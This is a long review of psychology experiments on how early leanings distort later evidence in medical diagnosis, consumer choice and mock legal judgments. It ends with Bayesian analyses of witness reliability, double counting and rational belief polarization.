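A doctor who settles on the wrong diagnosis early may read later symptoms as supporting it. *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 102 physicians and a control group of 36. The physicians read about three patients, each with two possible diagnoses, such as diabetes or depression for a patient with fatigue. Each case opened with a "steer", a set of findings that pointed strongly to one of the two diagnoses. The physicians then read neutral findings and rated how far each one favoured either diagnosis.

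The physicians distorted these findings towards the diagnosis they already favoured. On a 21-point scale, the average distortion was 1.78 points among those who had practised for ten years or less and 1.04 among those who had practised for longer. Kostopoulou and colleagues ended the third case with findings that contradicted the steer. Of the physicians who had followed the steer, 56% stuck with it, and those who had distorted more were more likely to do so.

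The next table shows several results on the nine-point scale. The physicians' figures were converted to it, and those for salespeople and wine drinkers come from Miller and colleagues.

| Participants | Choice | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | Two hypothetical restaurants | 1.37 |
| Physicians with ten years in practice or less | Two diagnoses | about 0.7 |
| Students | Gambles and other risky options | 0.46 |
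| Graduate students and university staff | Two real wines | 0.43 |
| Physicians with more than ten years in practice | Two diagnoses | about 0.4 |

The materials in these studies differ as much as the people do, so the results don't establish that experienced doctors are less biased than salespeople. A vague description of a restaurant leaves more room for interpretation than a blood test, or than the exact odds and prizes that Miller and colleagues gave their students. The comparison between more and less experienced physicians is safer because they all read the same cases.

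Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, used the same cases with separate scales for the two diagnoses. Their first study had 96 physicians and a control group of 43. In the second, 85 physicians gave their own control ratings a month before or after diagnosing the patients, so individual differences in medical knowledge could not skew the comparison.

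| Study | Overrating the leading diagnosis | Underrating the trailing diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1, compared with a control group | 0.20 points (d = 0.15) | 0.89 points (d = 0.73) |
| 2, compared with the physician's own ratings | 0.09 points (d = 0.07) | 0.82 points (d = 0.77) |

The scales had 11 points, and *d* is the average divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The physicians barely overrated the leading diagnosis but clearly underrated its rival. Nurek and colleagues' two baselines gave almost the same result in the second study, which suggests that ordinary differences of opinion don't explain much of the effect.

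Medical training emphasizes ruling things out, which may be why doctors are harder on the trailing diagnosis than shoppers are on the trailing backpack, but the rating scales may also be partly responsible. Nurek and Kostopoulou asked 50 family physicians to think aloud while they rated findings, half of them on a single scale and half on separate ones. The two groups were equally likely to speak favorably of the leading diagnosis, but they differed in how often they spoke unfavorably of the trailing one. Asking doctors about the trailing diagnosis seems to change how they think about it.

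These experiments don't show that an early steer usually determines the final diagnosis. In both of the studies by Nurek and colleagues, only about a third of the physicians still favoured the steered diagnosis after reading the contradictory findings, and 54% favoured its rival. All of them had read the same findings by then, so the later ones had counted for more. DeKay suspects that this was due to the procedure. The physicians answered one question about the three findings in the steer but six or nine about the three that contradicted it, which may have made the contradictory findings seem more important.

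A later experiment let doctors choose what to ask about, which made it more like a consultation. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, gave 148 family physicians a patient who might have a common, harmless condition or a rare, serious one. The available findings could not rule out the serious condition, so the patient needed a specialist. Physicians whose first guess was the harmless condition tended to rate later findings as supporting it and to keep it as their final diagnosis. Of those who kept it, 70% failed to refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious condition. The two groups looked at similar numbers of findings, so the missed referrals were not simply the result of a shorter search.

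Distortion statistically accounted for the whole link between the physicians' first and final diagnoses. But the physicians chose their own first diagnosis. A doctor who considers such symptoms harmless will start with the harmless condition, rate the findings as supporting it and finish with it, even if the first guess has no influence on the later judgments.

Diagnostic errors can also have other causes. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students cases containing conspicuous but misleading findings. They trace the resulting bias to students settling on a diagnosis too soon, which students can do without misreading any symptoms.

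### Whether distortion changes the choice

Miller and colleagues tested how much distortion depends on the subject of the choice and on the procedure, and whether it affects the final choice. In their first experiment, 515 students either served as controls or chose between pairs of risky options involving money, song downloads, frequent-flyer miles, votes or medical treatments. The underlying probabilities were the same throughout. In one pair, a winning marble from urn A paid $32 and one from urn B paid $20, but urn A also had a 23% chance of losing money, against 12% for urn B. Students were randomly assigned to see either the payoffs or the chances of loss first, and the other fourth.

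The first fact nearly always determined the early leader. Students then distorted the later facts towards that leader by an average of 0.41 points, with no significant difference between the five subjects. They chose an option 65% of the time if the first fact had favoured it and 38% of the time if it hadn't, although everyone eventually saw the same information.

To estimate how much of this gap came from distortion, the researchers used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't:

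total effect = a × b + c

Here *a* is the effect of the first fact on distortion (0.82, the gap between students steered one way and the other), *b* is how strongly distortion predicts the choice among people who saw the same first fact (1.03), and *c* is the effect of the first fact that distortion doesn't explain (0.69). The effect through distortion is 0.82 × 1.03, or about 0.84, which is a little over half of the total effect of 1.53. Both figures are logarithms of odds, so distortion on its own would multiply the odds of choosing an option by about 2.3. A cruder calculation puts distortion's share at just over a third, because adding distortion to the statistical model reduces the coefficient for the first fact from 1.09 to 0.69.

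A student's distortion score also includes personal taste, such as an unusual dislike of losing money. Miller and colleagues point out that taste can't explain the effect of the first fact, because they assigned the order of the facts at random. This answers the objection about taste well, but, as in the libel case, a strong leaning might still produce both the skewed ratings and the choice.

Two of their own results give this alternative some support. Over four successive choices, distortion fell by about 40%, but the first fact affected the fourth choice as much as it had affected the first. In the second experiment, with 214 students, some could see all the earlier information while they rated each new item. Their distortion was more than three times as large as the other students' (1.08 points against 0.30), probably because the reminder strengthened their leaning. Yet the first fact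 influenced their choices no more than it influenced the other students' choices.

If distortion drives choices, more distortion should lead to more biased choices. Miller and colleagues suggest that students who could see all the information reconsidered it at the end and corrected some of the bias. Their evidence is mixed because the students' strength of preference dropped back abruptly after the last item, but the option they named as the leader had been changing gradually all along.

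A third experiment tested whether the questions themselves create the bias by making people pick a favourite too soon. About half of the 223 students chose between gambles without answering any questions along the way. The first fact influenced them at least as much as it influenced the other students. The questions therefore did not cause the order effect, although distortion cannot be measured without ratings.

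DeKay and his colleagues' study of apartments also included ratings that the same participants gave each feature when they weren't choosing. Distortion predicted their choices even after accounting for those ratings, and so did distortion of the features that both apartments shared. This again rules out taste as the explanation, but a strong leaning toward one apartment could still have caused both the distortion and the choice.

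Early information can shift choices substantially, usually by 20 to 30 percentage points or more, according to DeKay. It can also lead people to choose an option they consider worse. The Stanford Center on Longevity summarises an experiment in which 41% of participants chose the inferior of two restaurants when the information was presented evenly. Two weeks later, the researchers arranged the information to give that restaurant an early lead, and 62% of the same people chose it.

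### Comparison with before-and-after ratings

DeKay treats information distortion and coherence shifts as the same phenomenon under two names, and notes how consistent the findings from the two methods have been. But they measure different things:

| | Stepwise method | Before-and-after ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Items that arrive after a leaning has formed | All items, including the earliest |
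| Usual baseline | Other people's ratings | The same person's earlier ratings |
| Direction that counts as bias | Towards the leader at that moment | Towards the final choice |
| Questions about the leaning | After every item | Once or not at all before the decision |

The worked example shows how the methods can disagree. Two of the three scores were distortions towards A, but the diner ended up preferring B. Measured towards B, the same ratings average −0.33 instead of +1.13. A before-and-after study would find a shift towards B only if the diner revised the earlier opinions of the service and the hygiene report. People seem to revise such opinions, as the participants who changed sides in the theft case did. The stepwise method can't detect these revisions because participants rate each item only once.

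A single process is the simplest explanation for both effects. A constraint network can produce both because a leading option strengthens the evidence for it, whether that evidence is new or old. The physicians in Nurek and colleagues' study supplied their own baselines and still showed distortion, so the effect doesn't depend on comparing one person with another.

Carlson and Pearo eliminated distortion by having people consider detailed descriptions of the options' attributes before the choice began. DeKay suggests that this fixes people's opinions of the attributes more firmly, which in a network would mean stronger outside support. This does not fit as neatly with the libel experiments, where students had also given their opinions beforehand but their ratings still shifted. Those students gave their opinions on vignettes about other companies and people, so perhaps they didn't firmly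 apply them to Quest and Smith. Researchers could check by measuring, in the same participants and the same case, how much people distort new evidence and how much they revise their reading of old evidence, and seeing whether the same people do both.

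## Early leanings and the order of evidence

If a leaning changes how people read later evidence, then whatever produced the leaning should have an outsized influence on the decision. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early information has more influence than late information, and a recency effect when late information has more. Take again a juror who hears an eyewitness for the prosecution and a friend who gives the defendant an alibi, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. If the juror starts at even odds and uses those values, the order makes no difference, since the product is 1 either way. But suppose the first witness creates a leaning that halves the strength of the second witness's evidence. The odds of guilt then end at 4 × 1/2 = 2, a 67% chance, if the eyewitness comes first, and at 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a 33% chance, if the friend does.

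DeKay calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people are especially likely to choose the option they happen to favour early. Experiments with shoppers support this, but experiments with legal cases have more often found that the last evidence counts most.

### Putting one brand ahead

In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) asked people to choose between two brands and first gave them information that favoured one. This biased choices towards the early leader when the brands were equally attractive overall, when the early leader was the inferior brand, and when participants never had to say which brand was ahead. The effect was weaker when the researchers encouraged people to think about one brand at a time. The products were backpacks, winter coats and restaurants, according to a United Press International report, *Study: Information order shapes bias* (2006).

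A brand that researchers consider inferior may still suit a particular shopper, so *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (Russo, Carlson and Meloy, 2006) relied on people's own judgments of which option was worse. Participants chose between two restaurants, then adjusted a third until it was exactly as attractive as the one they had rejected. They should therefore have preferred their original choice to the adjusted restaurant. Two weeks later they chose between those two. The blog post *Making bad choices, again* explains that the researchers had worked out for each person which order of attributes would most help the worse restaurant.

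In this experiment, an early lead for the worse restaurant raised the share of people choosing it from 41% to 62%. Those who chose it were as confident as those who chose the better one, and how much people said they had distorted the information was unrelated to how much they actually had. However, 41% chose the worse restaurant even without an early lead, so people can't have seen a large difference between the two.

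### Mock jurors and the last word

In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) tested the same prediction with the case of Hans H., the employee accused of stealing from his company's safe. In their first experiment, 221 people read five incriminating items, three exonerating ones and two neutral ones on a computer. They saw each item once and could not go back. Some people read all the incriminating items first, while others read a mixture from the start. Halfway through, about half of each group had to say which verdict they were leaning towards. The researchers expected this to strengthen any primacy effect.

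People who began with the incriminating items thought Hans was about ten percentage points *less* likely to be guilty. They also convicted somewhat less often, though that difference was not significant.

The second experiment, with 332 people, added a group that read the exonerating items first. These are the results for participants who stated a leaning:

| Evidence read first | Leaning towards guilty halfway | Final estimate of the chance of guilt | Guilty verdicts |
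|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exonerating | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The group least inclined to convict at the halfway point convicted most often at the end. Stating a leaning made almost no difference to this pattern. The regression results imply that conviction rates in the top and bottom rows differed by about 25 points when participants were asked for their leaning and 27 points when they were not.

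Individual leanings did predict what people thought later. Among people who had read the items in the same order, those who leaned towards guilty halfway through finally put the chance of guilt about 24 points higher than the rest did. But the leanings were not assigned, and some people may have found the case against Hans more convincing throughout. Engel and colleagues conclude that participants corrected for the one-sided evidence they had seen first. That may give them too much credit, because anyone who hears one side and then the other will change their mind to some extent, and a change that goes too far is a poor correction.

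Coherence shifts appeared as usual. Ratings of the evidence moved towards the verdict by about half a point on an eleven-point scale in every group. The researchers also reported in their 2020 article that these shifts did not account for the effect of order on judgments. In Miller and colleagues' experiments on gambles, by contrast, distortion statistically accounted for about half of that effect.

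The researchers suggest that coherence-based models of legal judgment may have to give recency more weight. The preprint had already argued that such models could explain either result, because early evidence may affect how people read later evidence, or the latest evidence may hold their attention and so have the highest activation in the network. The models are therefore hard to refute with an experiment on order unless someone specifies beforehand how strong each tendency is.

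Earlier legal experiments had produced conflicting results. Engel and colleagues cite one from 1969 that found a clear primacy effect and one from 1972 that found a recency effect in three of its four conditions.

### Searching against the leaning

Outside such experiments, people often choose what to look at next. Mischkowski, Glöckner and Lewisch (2021), in *Information search, coherence effects, and their interplay in legal decision making*, gave 315 people three mock criminal cases, each with twelve items of evidence arranged in a circle on a screen. For 185 participants, each item's label hinted at its contents, usually at which side it favoured. The others saw only random letter codes. After opening an item, participants rated how strongly it pointed to guilt or innocence, and then how likely it was that the defendant had committed the crime.

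The more strongly people leaned toward guilt, the more incriminating they rated the next item. Someone certain of guilt would rate it about 40 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than someone certain of innocence. This difference probably overstates the effect of the leaning, because the study had no control ratings to separate that effect from a general tendency to read evidence as incriminating.

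Participants who could see the labels tended to pick evidence against their leaning, although the researchers had expected them to look for support. This tendency shrank by more than half but remained significant when the analysis allowed for factors such as which items were still unopened. It appeared mostly in the middle of the search, around the fifth and seventh choices. More than 80% of participants looked at all the evidence in every case, so for most of them the search affected only the order in which they saw it.

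Mischkowski and colleagues think people were trying to be accurate because they had not yet decided, which fits Chaxel and colleagues' finding that shoppers don't favour supporting reviews before they choose. The instructions may also have contributed. Participants were told to convict only if guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, and in two of the cases fewer than 20% convicted. It makes sense for someone leaning towards acquittal to check the incriminating evidence, because it could still change their verdict.

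Like those shoppers, though, they still read what they found in a biased way.

### Judging after each item or only at the end

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1992 that order effects depend on whether people give a judgment after each item or only after seeing them all. When a task is short and simple, they expected item-by-item judgments to give more weight to later items (recency) and a single final judgment to give more weight to earlier ones (primacy). In complex tasks they expected recency either way, because people who can't hold all the evidence in mind will update their opinion as they go.

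In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) tested this with a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Each side had four items of evidence. In the first study, 81 people judged the chance of guilt after every item, and 78 judged it twice, once after each side's whole set. Those who judged item by item put the chance of guilt at 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did. Those who judged whole sets showed no significant effect of order in either their estimates or their verdicts.

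In the second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's all at once. Their final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on judging the *last* evidence step by step. But the second study had no item-by-item group of its own, and its small difference is in the direction of recency.

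Their conclusion also conflicts with the Hans H. experiments, where people who gave no judgment until the end still showed recency. One possible reason is that those people read the items one at a time, whereas Qiao and Lagnado showed all the items together to the people who judged them as a set. How people read the evidence may therefore matter more than the response mode.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, and used the answers to calculate what each person's next estimate should be under Bayes' rule. The actual estimates after each item were close to the calculated ones. But multiplying by the same likelihood ratios in either order gives the same result, and participants' final estimates differed with the order. Either an item seemed stronger when it came later, or small departures from the rule added up over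 eight steps. If later items did seem stronger, that would be the reverse of what a coherence shift predicts, since the later side's evidence went against the leaning that the earlier side had created.

Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*. They gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 120 people in Poland, two thirds of them judges, prosecutors or attorneys. One half of each summary pointed to guilt and the other to innocence. Participants' final ratings of guilt followed the second half more than the first. For some cases, participants also rated guilt after reading the first half, and this pushed their final ratings further toward the second half. An early judgment therefore strengthened recency, whereas Engel and colleagues had found that it made no difference, and it did not produce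 primacy in either study.

Wojciechowski and colleagues had predicted this from a model that uses probability rules from quantum theory, in which giving a judgment changes the person's state of mind. Contrast is a simpler explanation. A person who has just called someone probably guilty may be more struck by evidence of innocence. Participants filled in the booklets unsupervised, so they may not have read the halves in order. A supervised follow-up with psychology students found both effects. When the students judged disguised versions of the same cases three weeks later, only the recency effect appeared again, but many recognised the cases.

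### The order in which people decide whole cases

An earlier judgment can also affect a separate case. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 people. Three of the studies compared decisions on pairs of similar cases. In one pair, a hospital patient wanted to end his life on the premises to donate his organs, and participants decided whether this was lawful. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. In the second pair, starving shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a crewmate. Two of them killed a sleeping apprentice in one case, while in the other all three drew lots and the captain lost.

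| Case | Decision | Decided first | Decided after the paired case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with multiple sclerosis | Application granted | 62% | 39% |
| Patient with depression | Application granted | 21% | 9% |
| Sleeping apprentice | Guilty | 71% | 82% |
| Captain who lost the draw | Guilty | 37% | 48% |

The large change in the multiple sclerosis case seems to come from a wish to be consistent, since people who had just refused one patient became more willing to refuse the other. Consistency can't explain the apprentice case, where people judged the killers more harshly after being fairly lenient in another case. The increase in guilty verdicts narrowly missed statistical significance in this study, but it was larger in a repeat, from 71% to 92%.

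Troop and Lagnado considered whether the captain's case made people notice that the sailors could have drawn lots. If so, pointing this out directly should have had the same effect. They tried a short remark by the prosecutor, and then the true story of the whaleship *Essex*, whose starving crew drew lots. Neither raised convictions significantly, and neither did letting people discuss the case in groups.

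The facts in these cases were not in dispute, so the changes were in what people found acceptable, not in how they read ambiguous evidence. The changes are still relevant to leanings because they show that one judgment can make the next less similar to it as well as more similar.

### Attempts to reconcile the results

Memory might explain some of the recency effect, since late evidence is fresher. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Costabile and Klein in which incriminating evidence produced more guilty verdicts when it came late, perhaps partly because jurors remembered it better. The people judging Hans couldn't look back at earlier items, which would have made forgetting worse. But memory doesn't easily explain why rating the first half of a case strengthens the influence of the second half. Shoppers who read about one attribute at a time can also forget what they read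 earlier, and they still favour the early leader.

The strength of the evidence probably matters too. Two similar backpacks leave a lot of room for interpretation, so a slight early preference can settle the choice, but an alibi or a confident eyewitness can overturn a leaning. People then distort information in favour of the new leader, as in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, so late evidence that is strong enough to change the leaning may gain further weight from that distortion. This could also reasonably explain why the physicians abandoned the diagnosis they had first favoured. Although it explains why an early leaning may not last, it doesn't explain why evidence of a given strength should have more effect at the end than at the beginning.

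Choosing a restaurant also differs from working out who robbed a safe, because the diner is expressing a preference and the juror is making an inference that may be wrong. The juror may therefore take more care over contrary evidence. The search results are consistent with this, but physicians and mock jurors also distort new information. Concern for the truth therefore does not remove the bias, although it might limit how much the bias affects the final answer. A direct test would present the same material to some people as a matter of taste and to others as a matter of fact, but none of these experiments did this.

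In the experiments, both sides gained from having their evidence heard last. Convictions in Hans's case rose when the incriminating evidence came last, which a wish to be fair to the accused would not explain. German law gives the defendant the last word, while in American federal trials the prosecution may answer the defence's closing argument. Engel and colleagues recommend that the defendant speak last if the aim is to avoid false convictions. They acknowledge that a long trial, in which jurors hear the evidence more than once, might cancel the effect.

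The advantage may not extend to everything lawyers say. In *Combined anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) had 475 German law students judge a case after reading the sentences that the prosecution and the defence recommended. Both recommendations influenced the students, but the order of the recommendations had no effect.

It is harder to explain why order and coherence shifts were not linked. In Hans's case, people's ratings moved towards their verdict by the same amount whichever side they had heard last, and the effect of order did not work through these shifts. Late evidence may have counted for more when people decided, without seeming any stronger afterwards. Or it may have seemed stronger for a while, but no longer did by the time people gave their ratings, after the verdict.

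## When reinterpreting evidence is rational

A coherence shift is a mistake only if the ratings move further than they should, or in the wrong direction. Some movement is usually right, because evidence about who committed a crime is also evidence about which witnesses are telling the truth. In simple cases, Bayes' theorem gives the right amount. Its odds form, in which the likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds, is

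P(guilty | evidence) / P(innocent | evidence) = [P(evidence | guilty) / P(evidence | innocent)] × [P(guilty) / P(innocent)]

Hahn and Harris (2014) explain in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* why this is a sensible standard for anyone who wants accurate beliefs. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event the probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that forecasters who break the rules of probability receive larger penalties than necessary.

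### A witness who may be unreliable

Suppose a witness has a .6 probability of being reliable, meaning they know whether the defendant is guilty and tell the truth. Otherwise they say "guilty" half the time, whatever the truth. If the defendant is guilty, the probability that the witness says "guilty" is .6 + .4 × .5 = .8. If the defendant is innocent, only an unreliable witness would say "guilty", so the probability is .4 × .5 = .2. The likelihood ratio is .8/.2 = 4.

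The witness says "guilty". If the other evidence already puts the probability of guilt at .9, the probability that the witness is reliable becomes

(.6 × .9) / (.8 × .9 + .2 × .1) = .54/.74 ≈ .73

The numerator is the probability that the defendant is guilty and a reliable witness says so, and the denominator is the probability that a witness, reliable or not, says "guilty".

| Probability of guilt from other evidence | Probability of guilt after the testimony | Probability that the witness is reliable |
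|---|---|---|
| .9 | .97 | .73 |
| .5 | .80 | .60 |
| .1 | .31 | .23 |

Two jurors who heard the same witness could therefore disagree about the witness's reliability and both be right, given the other evidence each had heard. Similarly, participants changed their ratings of the eyewitness when researchers added DNA evidence to the theft case.

The example also shows that the norm of directionality is too strict if taken literally. The juror's belief in guilt rightly affects their opinion of the witness. Simon and Read allow for some of this, because their norm of invariance lets a person revise their view of a piece of evidence in light of something logically relevant. They also say their norms are not meant to be analytically exact.

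### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio is 4 in every row of the table. When other evidence puts the probability of guilt at .9, the odds are 9 to 1 before the testimony and 36 to 1 after it. The juror now thinks the witness is more reliable than before, but the testimony is no stronger. Recalculating the likelihood ratio with the new .73 probability that the witness is reliable would give 6.4 and wrongly bring the odds to 9 × 6.4, or about 58 to 1.

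That would count the same evidence twice. The juror raised their opinion of the witness only because the other evidence pointed to guilt, and the 9 already includes that evidence. The ratio of 4 also already allows for the chance that the witness is reliable. If the juror had instead learned from an optician that the witness had excellent eyesight, and this had raised the reliability to .73 before the testimony, 58 would be correct.

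Double counting matters more when the other evidence is weak. Suppose the juror starts at even odds, so the testimony should raise the probability of guilt to .80. The juror then uses that .80 to reassess the witness and raises the reliability to .71. This makes the testimony seem stronger, which raises the probability of guilt, which makes the witness seem even more reliable. The cycle settles at odds of about 6.2 to 1, a probability of .86, with no evidence beyond the witness's one-word testimony.

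Bidirectional reasoning can therefore be correct or incorrect, depending on how the juror uses the revised rating of the witness. A juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty can reasonably trust the witness more as a result, but should not then count that added trust as further evidence of guilt.

### Witnesses who contradict each other

Most coherence experiments use conflicting evidence. Suppose the other evidence is evenly balanced and two witnesses, each with a .6 probability of being reliable, disagree about the defendant's guilt. Their likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel out, so the probability of guilt stays at .5. But they can't both be reliable. The probability that the first is reliable falls to (.5 × .6 × .2)/.16 = .375, where .2 is the probability that the second witness is unreliable and says "innocent", and .16 is the probability of hearing these two statements. By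 symmetry, the probability that the second is reliable also falls to .375.

In the libel experiments, by contrast, one side's arguments became more convincing and the other side's less so. A Bayesian juror would show that pattern only if the other evidence were strong enough. If *p* is the probability of guilt from everything except the two witnesses, the juror ends up assigning a reliability of .75*p* to the prosecution witness and .75(1 − *p*) to the defence witness. The prosecution witness's reliability rises above its original .6 only if *p* exceeds .8. At .8 it stays at .6, while the defence witness's falls to .15.

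That last result resembles Engel and Glöckner's finding that people discounted the other side's evidence but barely changed their ratings of the evidence for their own side. But Engel and Glöckner assigned the roles at random, so acting for the prosecution gave nobody a reason to think guilt was more likely.

Shifting trust toward one side can also be rational when more sources support it. In the weather experiment, three sources favoured one destination and a fourth disagreed. If we treat the four as independent and equally reliable at .6, the reliability of each of the three should rise to .71 and the fourth's should fall to .04. The students' trust moved in those directions, but by much less. A smaller change is reasonable because one bad forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's general record.

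Agreement between witnesses can be informative too. Suppose two witnesses are either both reliable, with probability .6, or both guessing independently. If there are two equally likely suspects, guessers will agree half the time, so agreement raises the probability that the witnesses are reliable to .6/(.6 + .4 × .5) = .75. With ten equally likely suspects, guessers will agree only a tenth of the time, so agreement raises that probability to .94.

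Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and reliability in judicial reasoning*, proved a similar but more general result: when witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, they are more likely to be reliable the more coherent their statements are. This holds for Shogenji's measure of coherence, which divides the probability that a set of statements is true together by the product of their separate probabilities. But earlier work by Olsson and others had shown that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be *true*. The result also concerns the coherence of the statements as the witnesses gave them. If a juror makes the evidence fit by discounting the awkward parts, the fit provides no further evidence.

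People seem to judge messages and their sources together. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) conclude that a message affects how reliable people think its source is, and that the source's perceived reliability affects how much the message sways them.

### Rational polarization

If people can reasonably disagree about a witness, they may also reasonably move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists had often treated this belief polarization as irrational, particularly in Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that it can be rational.

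Suppose Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. Both have reasoned correctly from different assumptions. In general, people's beliefs can diverge if the evidence also depends on some further fact, such as who is playing white, and they have different expectations about that fact. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, and they agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction.

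A medical example shows how two doctors can diverge. A patient has one of four diseases, two of them "allozedic" (L1 and L2) and two "hypozedic" (Y1 and Y2). A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The doctors see two test results, one for L1 and one for Y1. Applying Bayes' theorem to the probabilities that Jern and colleagues give produces this table:

| Disease | Doctor A, before | Doctor A, after | Doctor B, before | Doctor B, after |
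|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (allozedic) | 5% | 9% | 40% | 76% |
| L2 (allozedic) | 30% | 8% | 25% | 7% |
| Y2 (hypozedic) | 25% | 7% | 30% | 8% |
| Y1 (hypozedic) | 40% | 76% | 5% | 9% |

Doctor A goes from 65% to 82% sure that the disease is hypozedic, and Doctor B becomes equally sure that it is allozedic. Each becomes more confident by dismissing the test result that seemed unlikely to begin with.

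Lord and colleagues had accepted that people may reasonably trust a study less if it contradicts what they know. But they called it a sin to then use the discounted evidence to strengthen the belief that led people to discount it. Jern and colleagues reply that their doctors do exactly that. The reply is correct, because a single application of Bayes' theorem both casts doubt on the unlikely test result and makes each doctor more confident. A doctor who then applied the theorem again, treating the favoured result as more accurate, would be counting the same evidence twice.

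Jern and colleagues also modelled the death penalty experiment. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that executions deter crime but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree. She also believes that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to come out either way, whereas if they are right, 90% of studies get the right answer. Two conflicting studies are then more likely if the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks most experts probably disagree with her, the conflict raises her confidence from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite beliefs about deterrence and about what most experts think, becomes surer that executions don't deter crime. Nobody knows whether the original participants thought anything like this, and Jern and colleagues say only that the published data can't rule it out.

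An experiment with 417 people recruited online used a version of the medical problem to test whether people polarize when they should. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, then two conflicting test results. Some also had to say which test was more likely to be right. Of these, 43% became more certain when Bayes' theorem implied that they should, compared with 22% of a control group whose results should have cancelled out. When they should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group. Without the extra question, the differences were smaller, and people who should have become more certain most often became less certain. People were therefore sensitive to the right considerations, but many still gave the wrong answer.

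Jern and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the libel case in which Smith was either a crook or a watchdog. If dishonest people tend to say false things, learning that Smith is a crook is a reason to doubt everything he says, including that a bulletin board resembles a telephone system. This is a weak defence of doubting the analogy, because a judge can assess an analogy without trusting the person who makes it. The defence may also be unnecessary, since Smith's character had no significant effect on ratings of the analogy. It is much stronger for judgments about whether Smith's message was well founded. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their account can't explain shifts that depend on the order of the evidence, such as those that Bond and colleagues found.

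### Bias against what standard

Hahn and Harris treat bias as a systematic departure from accuracy. They argue that much research on motivated reasoning shows only that people responded to something the experimenters considered irrelevant. They want researchers to work out what an ideal reasoner would do in the same experiment, because intuitions about this are often wrong.

Their main example is the finding that people think they are less likely than average to suffer misfortunes such as serious illness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of the population has a family history of a disease and a 55% risk of getting it, while everyone else has a 5% risk. The average risk is then 10%. If people compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much lower) to 3 (much higher), those without the history might all answer −1 and those with it 3. The average answer is −0.6,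 so the population looks optimistic even though everyone has estimated their own risk correctly.

Coherence researchers face a similar problem. They compare people's ratings with the same people's earlier ratings or with a control group's. Neither baseline is the rating an ideal reasoner would give after reading the case.

Hahn and Harris also describe experiments from the 1960s that did compare people's judgments with Bayes' theorem. Participants saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags with known mixtures, and estimated which bag the chips came from. Their estimates moved in the right direction but by less than the theorem required, a pattern researchers called conservatism. A juror who underweights evidence and counts it twice could come close to the right answer by accident.

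### How much freedom Bayes' theorem allows

Cohen (1989), in *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning*, goes much further in defending reinterpretation. Bayes' theorem requires a person's probabilities at any one time to be consistent with one another, but Cohen points out that it doesn't require them to keep their initial probabilities.

Suppose an intelligence officer has radar reports of trucks near the front and is 90% sure that the enemy will attack. The officer then looks for artillery and finds none. If the probability of finding none is .2 before an attack and .8 otherwise, the probability of an attack should fall to 69%. But the officer might reflect that foliage could hide artillery, and change these figures to .4 and .6. The officer might also decide that the trucks could hardly have been civilian, and raise the original 90% to 99%. Bayes'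 theorem now gives about 99%, so the officer is more confident of an attack after finding no artillery than before looking for it.

This seems too permissive. The officer may have good reasons to reconsider the foliage, but the same procedure could justify a shift in any direction. Cohen describes a study in which experienced army intelligence officers tended to grow more confident in whichever line of attack the scenario had first suggested, while receiving evidence both for and against it. Any one officer's beliefs might have been consistent, but the overall pattern shows that the first suggestion affected how the officers read the later evidence. Cohen accepts that it seems irrational for people to spend effort collecting information if they already know how they will interpret it.

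A Bayesian rule describes this limit. A person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Dorst calls this the "martingale property" in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. In the witness example, a juror who puts the probability of guilt at .9 has a .74 chance of hearing "guilty", which would raise that probability to .97, and a .26 chance of hearing "innocent", which would lower it to .69. The weighted average is .9, so the juror may well become surer of guilt but can't expect to on average. The witness's reliability likewise averages .6 over the two possible statements.

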